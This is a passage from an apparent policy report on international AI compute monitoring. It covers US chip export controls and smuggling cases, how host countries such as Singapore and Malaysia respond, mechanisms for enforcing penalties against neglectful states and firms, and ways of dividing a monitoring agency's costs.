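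In November 2025, prosecutors brought charges over chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026, they charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send about $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Those charges remain unproven. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involves chips for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

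Punishment can be slow, however. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines to China through its Korean subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says the penalty was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. If a case over AI chips took as long, the buyer could use the chips for most of their useful life before anyone was penalized.

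### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS released a rule that extends the controls to remote use of chips. It took effect three days later. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the rule's two main parts.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

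Exporters also need a licence to supply a data centre in any foreign country if they know it gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia would have far exceeded it. At the realistic speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so this limit is far stricter than the compute thresholds proposed for safety agreements.

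BIS anticipated some of the evasion that worries Heim and colleagues. It counts linked data centres as one if they share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing its chips between several buildings. A customer could probably still use several unconnected providers in turn and stay under the limit at each. Chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them to serve Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

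Companies do much of the checking. Foreign data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. This resembles the bank-style customer check that Egan and Heim proposed, except that BIS wants to know the customer's nationality rather than what it is training.

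The exemption for American buyers would make little sense in a safety regime. The United States has less need to license its own companies' purchases abroad because it can punish them at home if they divert chips. But those companies are also the most able to train frontier models, so a safety regime that excused them from its strictest rules would miss most of what it was set up to monitor.

### What host countries gain and lose

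Singapore earns money from chips that are mostly shipped elsewhere. It accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1% of the chips were used in the country, because many multinational companies are billed in Singapore for goods delivered to other places. Singapore's customs officers therefore can't inspect most of the chips that its companies buy. According to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*, the government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but it will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them.

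Singapore has done some of this work with little American help. It began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, months before it learned that BIS was also interested in the company. It wanted information about servers from Super Micro but got very little, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI also gave little help, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. American investigators may have had good reasons for withholding information from an open case. Even so, the United States wanted this monitoring and, in this case, held back a partner that was trying to do it.

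The November rule applies to Singapore despite its cooperation. The day after the rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help with more American checks and said his government knew exactly how companies had deployed the chips inside Singapore. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that the two governments have since agreed to work out how Singapore's users can keep their access. Meanwhile, local data-centre companies need licences that Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't need.

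Malaysia has more to lose from strict policing because it hosts so many data centres. It has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (roughly $94 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry fell nearly 20% the day after BIS released the rule. As long as Chinese companies could legally rent data-centre capacity there, Malaysia had little reason to turn them away.

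Malaysia has nevertheless begun requiring permits for moving American AI chips, even those only passing through, as The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* describes. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An international chip register would need much the same records. Malaysia is probably doing this to protect its supply of American chips, since the missing chips do it no obvious harm.

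The United Arab Emirates has done best. In July 2026 BIS approved its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. The November rule added a licence requirement for the country but kept an exception for approved companies. BIS cited the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion, and the 2025 chip deal came with strict security and reporting duties. But BIS also cited the Emirates' military partnership with the United States, and the Emirates promised to match its data-centre investments at home with investments in the United States, so it is hard to say how much of the reward was for monitoring. A small country comparing the Emirates with Singapore might conclude that investment and military support count for more than careful inspections.

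These cases support the prediction that host countries monitor too little when the benefits go elsewhere. They also suggest that hosts respond quickly when their own access is at risk. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates when reviewing licences for the five countries. Wealthier allies don't always match American controls either. BIS complains in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* that partners' controls still differ from its own, particularly on chipmaking equipment. Some of this difference may be due to free-riding, but allies that sell such equipment also have a commercial reason to disagree.

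### Location checks and the San Francisco Declaration

Congress may soon require chipmakers to help with monitoring. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on advanced chips, and would oblige manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion. It was introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final version. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

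Location checks would help most against smuggling. They could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not that a Chinese company was renting a chip that had stayed in Malaysia. Detecting such rentals still depends on honest customer records.

Another bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information brings in. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the rewards would come from a fund financed by the fines. On a fine as large as the one Applied Materials paid, an informant would receive at least $25 million, without new money from Congress.

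International commitments are much weaker. The San Francisco Declaration came out of Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The declaration, as given in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce the signatories' "respective policies" on sensitive technologies. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that these include technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. On smuggling, governments have therefore promised to help one another enforce rules that may differ from country to country.

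The Pax Silica declaration proposes five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience and one on supply chain security hubs, but none is an inspectorate. Pax Silica is not legally binding, as The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out, so a signatory could neglect the work without breaking a treaty.

Its membership also doesn't match the smuggling routes well. Of the five countries in the November rule, only Singapore was among the first ten signatories. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.

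### Whether one supplier can carry the cost

The United States can easily afford the enforcement budget. The extra $215 million that BIS requested equals about eight days of Nvidia's revenue from less advanced chips for China in the three months to October. In 2025 the bureau's enforcement arm cost $87 million and produced $192 million in penalties, plus more than $81 million in forfeitures, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. A monitoring regime couldn't rely on fines for funding, because they would stop if everyone complied.

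A dominant supplier also has powers that no amount of funding can provide. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that, even before the November rule, Nvidia had cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data-centre operators that most of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. One company's sales policy can thus affect data centres across a continent, which is an advantage over older inspection regimes.

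But the United States bears only part of the cost. Foreign data centres pay for customer checks, host governments pay for their own investigations and lose business, and chipmakers lose sales. These costs don't appear in the bureau's budget, and the countries that bear them had no vote on the rules. American officers also depend on host countries to let them visit sites, as they did at Megaspeed.

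### Whether the controls help or hinder an agreement

China's foreign ministry responded to the November rule by promising "necessary measures", and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The commerce ministry also said the rule went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed. A truce in their trade dispute expires on 10 January 2027, so China will soon have an opportunity to retaliate.

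The two leaders met on 19 November despite the dispute. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip controls. Both governments can evidently discuss AI incidents while fighting over hardware. A chip register would be harder to discuss during such a dispute, because China would suspect that the United States wanted to use it to enforce its export controls.

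The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. Shares in its largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9% after the announcement, as investors expected more demand for domestic chips. If China needs fewer imported chips, a monitoring regime could offer it less in return for joining.

American policy has changed too often for that offer to be very credible anyway. In January 2026 BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, having previously refused them, and by November Nvidia had stopped selling them there. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) describes a growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that keeping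 a safety agreement would secure a supply of chips.

The controls probably make a shared regime easier for countries that only host data centres. Malaysia is starting to collect the necessary records, data centres are learning to check their customers, and location checks may soon be standard on American chips. Singapore might find a multilateral agreement easier to enforce than the present rules, since its law on strategic goods already follows multilateral export-control regimes. For now, though, many of these records serve one government's controls. Other countries would have little reason to treat the system as theirs until the United States shared the records with a common agency and accepted the same checks on its own companies.

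## Enforcement against states and firms that neglect monitoring

When a foreign buyer misuses American chips, one government investigates, decides and imposes the penalty. Members of a shared regime would instead have to punish one another, and each might prefer to leave that to the rest because punishment, like monitoring, is a public good. A country that stops trading with a neglectful state loses the business, while every member becomes safer if the state reforms.

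Suppose 20 countries each earn $10 million a year by selling AI goods to a state that has stopped auditing its data centres. Resumed audits would be worth $50 million a year to each country in added security. If one country stops selling, the chance that audits resume rises by 2 percentage points, which is worth only $1 million a year to it, so it keeps selling. If all 20 stopped, the chance would rise by 40 points, and each would gain $20 million a year for the $10 million it gave up.

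### Who would detect neglect, and who would decide

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would audit governments rather than companies. It would certify countries that had written the agreed standards into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain lay in an uncertified country, and could refuse to send chips there. Belfield relies on the second penalty, a halt to large exports of the newest chips.

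*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Public AI safety institutes would examine every model above a compute threshold, ideally including military ones. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the model's development.

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

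| Design | Who detects neglect | Who decides | Penalty for a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Auditors from the international organisation | The organisation | Loss of certificate, followed by trade bans |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | An international AI agency | The agency judges compliance; supplier states act | No large shipments of the newest chips |
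| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Safety institutes, inspectors, cloud providers' reports | Safety institutes judge models; governments enforce | None listed |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Intelligence services, a technical body, whistleblowers | The Executive Council, and states acting themselves | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |

The treaty leaves enforcement to the states that sign it, which works only when a government is trying to control its companies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others may suspend it. But suspending the safety rules would make everyone less safe, so they might hesitate to do it over a few missed audits. Scholefield and colleagues themselves consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, and a final treaty could add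 them.

The MIRI draft sets severe penalties but has a weak procedure for imposing them on its two leading members. The Council must approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's request, and its proactive decisions require consensus. Either leading member could therefore probably block an inspection of its own territory. The best reply is that each would watch the other with satellites and spies, which the draft forbids parties to obstruct, and that a veto would arouse suspicion.

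The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. If governments believed this, they would have a strong reason to act even if the consequences for them were serious. But most neglect would be more routine, such as filing a chip report late. Nobody would believe a threat to sabotage a data centre over that, so diplomats would have to deal with most cases.

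### Making punishment the default

In a stronger version of the certification plan, a country could be certified only if its law already banned AI trade with uncertified countries. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) notes that governments would then need collective action to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

In the example above, a country kept $10 million a year by continuing to sell. If that meant losing a certificate worth $500 million a year in trade, it would stop. Its customs officers could also turn the goods away without a new political decision.

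But the organisation must still decide to withdraw the first certificate, and its members may press it not to. A government that wants to keep selling to the offender can avoid breaking the boycott by persuading the board that the offender's audits are adequate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states have divergent interests in AI, unlike in aviation, and that these could paralyse the organisation. A permanent staff independent of the members would help. Publishing audit results would also help, because the board could then overrule its auditors only in public.

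The evidence on treaties in general favours penalties linked to trade. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in 2022 and found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed likely to make the other treaties more effective. Trade treaties may do better partly because governments sign them to do what they already want to do, so adding a trade clause to a monitoring agreement might not make it as successful.

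### Trade limits that worked

The Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989. Its members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A non-member could be exempted if the members found that it was meeting the treaty's requirements anyway. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Trade bans that succeed this fully cost the members very little, because there is no country left to apply them to.

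The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They concluded in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. The certification plan would need a ban of this kind. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but can't tell whether an engineer designed it with help from an uncertified AI model. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members could start with chips, cloud services and direct access to AI models, and leave ordinary goods out.

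The economist William Nordhaus studied tariffs as a penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model, 15 regions choose whether to join a club whose members charge a minimum price for carbon emissions. Members put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions much was stable, because each region did better by leaving. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, none of the tariffs he tested, up to 10%, kept every region in.

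In this model, a large club that taxes imports also pushes down the prices that foreign sellers receive, so its members gain at outsiders' expense and have less reason to leave enforcement to others. This gain depends on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which would require a large concession from the countries paying them.

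For many countries, monitoring compute would cost far less than cutting emissions. Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods a year to club members and would have to spend $50 million a year on proper data-centre checks. If a 3% tariff cost its exporters even half of the $3 billion charged, staying out would cost 30 times as much as the checks. But if a country thinks it would lose its lead in AI or expose its military secrets by joining, membership is more like the $100 carbon price.

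### Public lists and ratings

Publishing a bad rating demands little of governments, and private companies may then punish whoever received it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, has countries review one another's laws and how well they work in practice. Countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates, as *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) explains. For worse cases, FATF asks governments to take precautions or countermeasures. *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) names North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

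Governments turn these lists into duties for businesses. The Government of Bermuda's *AML-ATF Ministerial Advisory* (2026) applies to financial institutions, casinos, estate agents and dealers in high-value goods, among others. Bermuda's rules require closer checks on riskier customers. A bank that ignores such rules risks a fine, so it has its own reason to be careful with clients from listed countries, or to drop them.

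Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The effect is hard to isolate because listed countries tend to have other problems that put investors off. Still, the United Arab Emirates, now a major buyer of AI chips, was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened its money-laundering controls to get off it.

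An AI list could work in a similar way if chipmakers, cloud companies and insurers had to make extra checks on business with listed countries. But the financial lists have been much harder on weak countries than on strong ones. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying company owners, but the country never appeared on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put Russia on either list, although Ukraine has asked it to. North Korea has not reformed despite more than a decade under the harshest warnings. The lists work best on countries that need foreign money and that other governments are willing to offend.

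Bermuda's advisory also notes that FATF has not yet reviewed many jurisdictions, so a country's absence from the lists doesn't mean that its controls are good. An AI list would need to distinguish countries that had passed a review from those that had not been reviewed.

Aviation safety ratings have more direct consequences. A United Nations agency audits how well its 193 members supervise their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides for itself whether countries meet the agency's standards. Airlines from a country that fails the FAA's assessment can't add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not open new American routes, while American airlines could still expand in Mexico.

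The FAA's threat is credible partly because it protects American passengers directly, and because the downgrade gave American airlines an advantage instead of costing them business. A country that refused cloud services from a badly supervised neighbour might likewise protect its own users and help its own cloud companies. But governments might then find fault with foreign regulators for commercial reasons. Audits by a common body would make this harder.

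### Withholding chips and models

Only the few governments that control the chip supply chain need to enforce Belfield's penalty of refusing to sell chips. He thinks they would have their own reasons to do it. They wouldn't want a compute haven to build dangerous systems with their chips, or to undercut domestic companies by ignoring rules that those companies had to follow. Refusing to sell also costs manufacturers little while chips are scarce, since other customers will buy them. In a glut, manufacturers would press their governments for exceptions.

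The suppliers could still undercut one another. Existing export-control groups have a "no undercut" policy, under which one member doesn't approve a sale that another has refused. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger arrangement, in which members share one list of restricted countries and exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority. Governments would then no longer decide on sales that benefit their own companies, but the United States would give up some of its freedom to decide who gets chips.

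Ansari points out that chip controls depend on the ability to detect diversion and check how buyers use the chips, but don't themselves provide it. If members cut off a state's chip supply because it monitors poorly, the cut-off might fail for the same reason. The state could also rent chips abroad. Of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

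Belfield expects critics to call his agreement unfair because a few countries would decide who may have a valuable technology. Critics say the same of the nuclear treaty it imitates. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent the agreement. He replies that the United States already restricts the whole world's access to chips and will probably continue to, but under his agreement a country would at least know what it had to do to get them. This reply holds only if importers still trust suppliers to honor the agreement after so many changes in American policy.

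Withdrawing access to finished models is a faster penalty than a chip embargo. An embargo takes months or years to hurt, while businesses notice the loss of a model the same day. In 2026 the United States required a licence before Anthropic could export its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and foreigners regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. The licence requirement wasn't a punishment for neglecting monitoring, but it shows how quickly a government can act. Using this penalty would also harm many businesses that had no part in their government's neglect, and after one such shock they might choose a supplier in another country.

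### Penalties for companies

Trager and colleagues suggest that each country issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP and another for the firm itself. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not serve unlicensed developers. Data centre operators would therefore detect many breaches, and the national regulator would decide on the penalty.

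A cloud company gains nothing directly by turning away an unlicensed developer, so enforcement has to put the company's own licence at stake. Suppose such a developer offers it $300 million a year. If the company earns $20 billion a year from its licensed business and accepting the offer carries a 5% chance of losing that business for a year, the expected loss is $1 billion, and it should refuse.

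Regulators may hesitate to revoke a large cloud company's licence because hospitals, banks and government offices depend on its services. The company knows this, and the chance of losing its licence may be close to zero. A smaller penalty would be more credible, such as barring the company from hosting new training runs for six months while leaving its ordinary services alone.

A small country might have no regulator able to check these companies. The International AI Organisation would offer to monitor them at the government's request, leaving the government to impose the fines. That would help a country that lacks expertise, but a government that wants to protect its companies wouldn't request monitoring.

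Liability shifts punishment to the people and companies harmed, who have a strong reason to pursue the developer because they collect the damages. Punishment then no longer depends on someone acting for everyone else's benefit. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

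Liability works less well against the largest harms. Suppose spending $50 million on better monitoring would reduce the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. The monitoring is worth $200 million to society. But a start-up with $2 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so the monitoring reduces its expected liability by only $20 million. It would save money by skipping the monitoring, whereas a company able to pay the full $20 billion would not. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, and an insurer would probably want to see good logs before selling it. For a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurers as well, governments would still need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

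Victims also need evidence, and as in the Medicare breach, they may depend on the developer's own records. When a developer can't produce logs that the law required, courts could presume that the logs would have supported the victim's claim. Foreign victims would benefit from an American law only if American courts heard their cases. A missing entry in a chip register usually harms no identifiable person, so Trager and colleagues are right to want separate penalties for breaking the standards, even when no one has suffered damage.

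### A state that makes its own chips

If China could make enough good chips, members could no longer punish it by withholding chips, but they could still withhold chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of these supplies to work for some years. The regime they describe would also halt any factory whose production inspectors couldn't track, but a government that had refused inspectors would probably not agree to close its factories.

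Refusing Chinese products would hurt China more, since it exported about $3.6 trillion of goods in 2024. It would also invite retaliation. China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two countries agreed to a truce. A few smaller countries acting alone would have even less chance of outlasting China in a trade war.

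The MIRI draft would make China one of the two founders, with a veto over changes, to avoid this fight. China would be less likely to see enforcement as an attack if it had helped write the rules, and it could gain American restraint in return for its own. Belfield's agreement offers much less to a government that is already trying to do without foreign chips.

### A great power that nobody can punish cheaply

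The same difficulty applies to the United States. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those they help impose on regional powers. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They discuss an international monopoly on the most advanced AI as one alternative, which would need less intrusive monitoring but require states to give up more sovereignty to create it.

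Smaller states can sometimes act against a great power's product, even if they can't punish its government. After two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and European regulators followed the next day. The FAA, which had certified it, grounded it on 13 March. Each regulator could protect its own passengers without waiting for the others, and once enough of them had acted, the FAA was isolated. Countries could likewise refuse an American AI model whose developer hadn't let anyone check it. But the regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes, and banning an AI model's sale abroad would not stop the developer from training it at home.

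Exposure has also worked on China. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, were rising again. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The protocol's other members imposed no trade penalty, but China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The government had little to lose by complying, since the culprits were mostly small factories making insulating foam rather than a programme it valued. Foreign instruments could also measure the gas without China's permission, which would rarely be possible with a training run.

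Between the United States and China, the strongest penalty is probably that the other side would resume development, as in the model of a pause. That penalty needs no coalition, but it is far too drastic for a missed audit. The two could agree beforehand on smaller penalties. For example, if one refused an inspection, the other could refuse one of equal importance until the dispute was settled. Each would lose some information, but neither would have to abandon the agreement to respond.

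### When penalties drive states out

After a decade of disputes with the IAEA, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later built nuclear weapons. A monitoring regime that punished members harshly could also lose them, along with any access its inspectors had.

One way to discourage neglectful members from leaving is to treat outsiders worse than members who fall short. Suppose a neglectful member would lose $200 million a year in restricted trade, while an outsider would lose $1 billion. Leaving would cost the state another $800 million a year and gain it nothing unless it badly wanted to escape the monitoring itself. The grey list also gives countries a reason to stay, because a listed country has an agreed plan for getting off the list.

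The threat of losing trade may keep an ordinary country in the agreement, but the departure of a very large one could make its trading partners leave as well. Trager and colleagues recognise this danger in the stronger version of their plan. If the United States left, the remaining members' laws would require them to stop trading AI goods with it. A member with $6 billion of such trade with the United States and $4 billion with the other members would lose less by leaving, and its departure would raise the cost of staying for the rest. Trager and colleagues expect that the plan, if it survived at all, might then fall back to its weaker version, in which each country chooses whether to restrict trade.

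Members could agree in advance that the duty to boycott outsiders would lapse automatically if a country with, say, more than a fifth of the world's AI trade left, while the audits and shared records continued. This would protect the monitoring from a trade war that the members couldn't win. But the United States, which has the most AI compute, would then know it could leave without facing a general boycott, so it would have less reason to stay.

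## Ways of dividing the cost

If a large member left a monitoring agency, the damage would depend partly on how much of the budget that member had been paying. Suppose the agency costs $400 million a year, and one state has 30% of the members' combined income and 70% of their AI chips. That state would owe $120 million a year if members paid in proportion to income, and $280 million if they paid in proportion to compute. The members could instead put a levy on new chips, which would come to $40 per chip if manufacturers sold ten million a year.

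The hypothetical state resembles the United States, which has about a quarter of the world's economic output and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 72% of the world's AI compute.

### Paying by income

Most UN bodies divide their budgets mainly by national income. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) starts from each member's average national income over three and six years, then makes deductions for debt and for low income per head. If a country's income per head is half the world average, the low-income deduction removes 40% of its income from the calculation. No member pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. On a budget of $400 million, the United States would owe $88 million, China $80 million, Malaysia $1.3 million, and a least developed country at most $40,000.

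The IAEA starts with the UN scale and then "shields" poorer members by giving them a discount on the safeguards part of its budget. It has been phasing this out for nearly twenty years. The scale for 2026 still lists 122 members as shielded, but only those in the last of four categories get a discount, and they pay 88% of their basic rate. A country in that category with a basic rate of 0.1% would pay about €152,000 towards safeguards instead of €172,000. It would still pay the full 0.1% of the rest of the budget. Another 32 members pay more than their basic rates to make up the difference.

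Under an income scale, a state gains nothing by hiding chips, because its dues don't depend on them. But it pays little of the cost its own companies create. If a new data centre costs the agency $2.5 million a year to inspect, the invented state pays $750,000 of that and the other members pay the rest.

A scale also sets what members owe but doesn't ensure that they pay it. At the end of February 2026, the United States owed the UN's food agency $156 million plus €102 million, more than half of it from earlier years, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026).

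At least one AI proposal, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, includes assessed contributions. Only members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay them, and those members would choose their own scale. The income formula and the shielding come from the UN and the IAEA.

### Paying by compute, or by inspection

Shipping provides a precedent for charging countries by the compute they host. Members of the International Maritime Organization pay mainly according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, so Panama and Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships, pay more than most rich countries. A country that became a haven for AI compute would likewise pay for the chips it attracted, and could recover the money from the companies that brought them.

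To divide the cost by chips, members would first have to agree which country each chip counts towards. A data centre in Malaysia may contain American-owned chips that a Chinese company rents. Charging the host country is simplest, because inspectors can see where a chip is more easily than who is using it.

This would reward states for hiding chips, but only slightly. Suppose there are 20 million chips and the invented state has 14 million. If it hid a million of them, its share would fall from 70% to 68.4%, saving it $6.3 million a year. At $40,000 each, the hidden chips would be worth $40 billion, and no state would hide that many just to save on dues. A more likely problem is that officials would stop looking very hard for chips missing from their register, since each one they found would add to their state's bill.

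Another possibility is to charge each state for its own inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries that declare chemical weapons normally pay for the inspectors who monitor the weapons' storage and destruction. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense.

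A state that pays for each visit has a reason to keep good records, because they make visits shorter. It also has a reason to argue that it needs fewer visits. Charging for surprise inspections is a bigger problem, because a rival could run up the state's bill by making groundless accusations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members consider charging an accuser that abuses the procedure. A compute agency could pay for surprise inspections from its common budget and recover the cost from whichever side had acted in bad faith.

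### A levy on chips

The international fund that compensates victims of oil spills from tankers shows how a levy could work. Governments report which companies receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, and those companies pay the fund directly.

A levy on chips would be easier to collect than one on oil because so few companies make chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, and TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, isn't a UN member, but it already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Chinese chip factories would also have to collect the levy.

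A levy of $40 per chip would hardly affect the price. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the levy would add roughly 0.1%. Smuggled chips may cost more than legal ones, and these prices are two years old, but IFP's more recent figure of over $3 million for a full rack gives a similar result. It works out to about $42,000 per chip, including the other equipment, if the rack holds 72. Even on a $10,000 chip, the levy would add only 0.4%.

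Governments have already charged far more than a monitoring levy would. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China, which would be $6,000 on a $40,000 chip. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, considers this an export tax and says it appears to be unconstitutional. Macao News (2025) reported that Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment called charging a fee to relax security controls "a terrible precedent". A monitoring levy should therefore apply to every chip, wherever the buyer is, and paying it shouldn't exempt anyone from the rules.

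Collecting the money at the factory also removes most of the incentive to hide chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. If the factory records each chip and collects the $40 before delivery, the buyer saves nothing by losing track of it later. A refundable deposit could also reward good records. If buyers paid $1,000 per chip and got it back when inspectors confirmed the chip had been destroyed, a company that lost track of 100,000 chips would forfeit $100 million. This would discourage carelessness more than smuggling, because a smuggler could add $1,000 to the price.

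The agency's revenue would rise with chip sales, and its workload would rise roughly in step. Members wouldn't need to reach consensus on a larger budget every two years, which has been difficult at the IAEA. But a slump in sales could halve the agency's income in a year when it had just as many data centres to inspect, so it would need a large reserve.

### Fees on developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose fees on AI companies to pay for independent evaluations in the United States. The fees would fund work on the safety of AI systems rather than compute monitoring, but the same companies would be paying. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers profit from the risks they create and know more about them than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

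If ten developers shared the $400 million budget equally, each would pay $40 million a year, or 4% of the cost of a single $1 billion training run. A fee on each run above the compute threshold would be a mistake, because developers could avoid it by stopping just short or splitting the run. Charging developers for all their large-scale computing in a year would give them less reason to do either.

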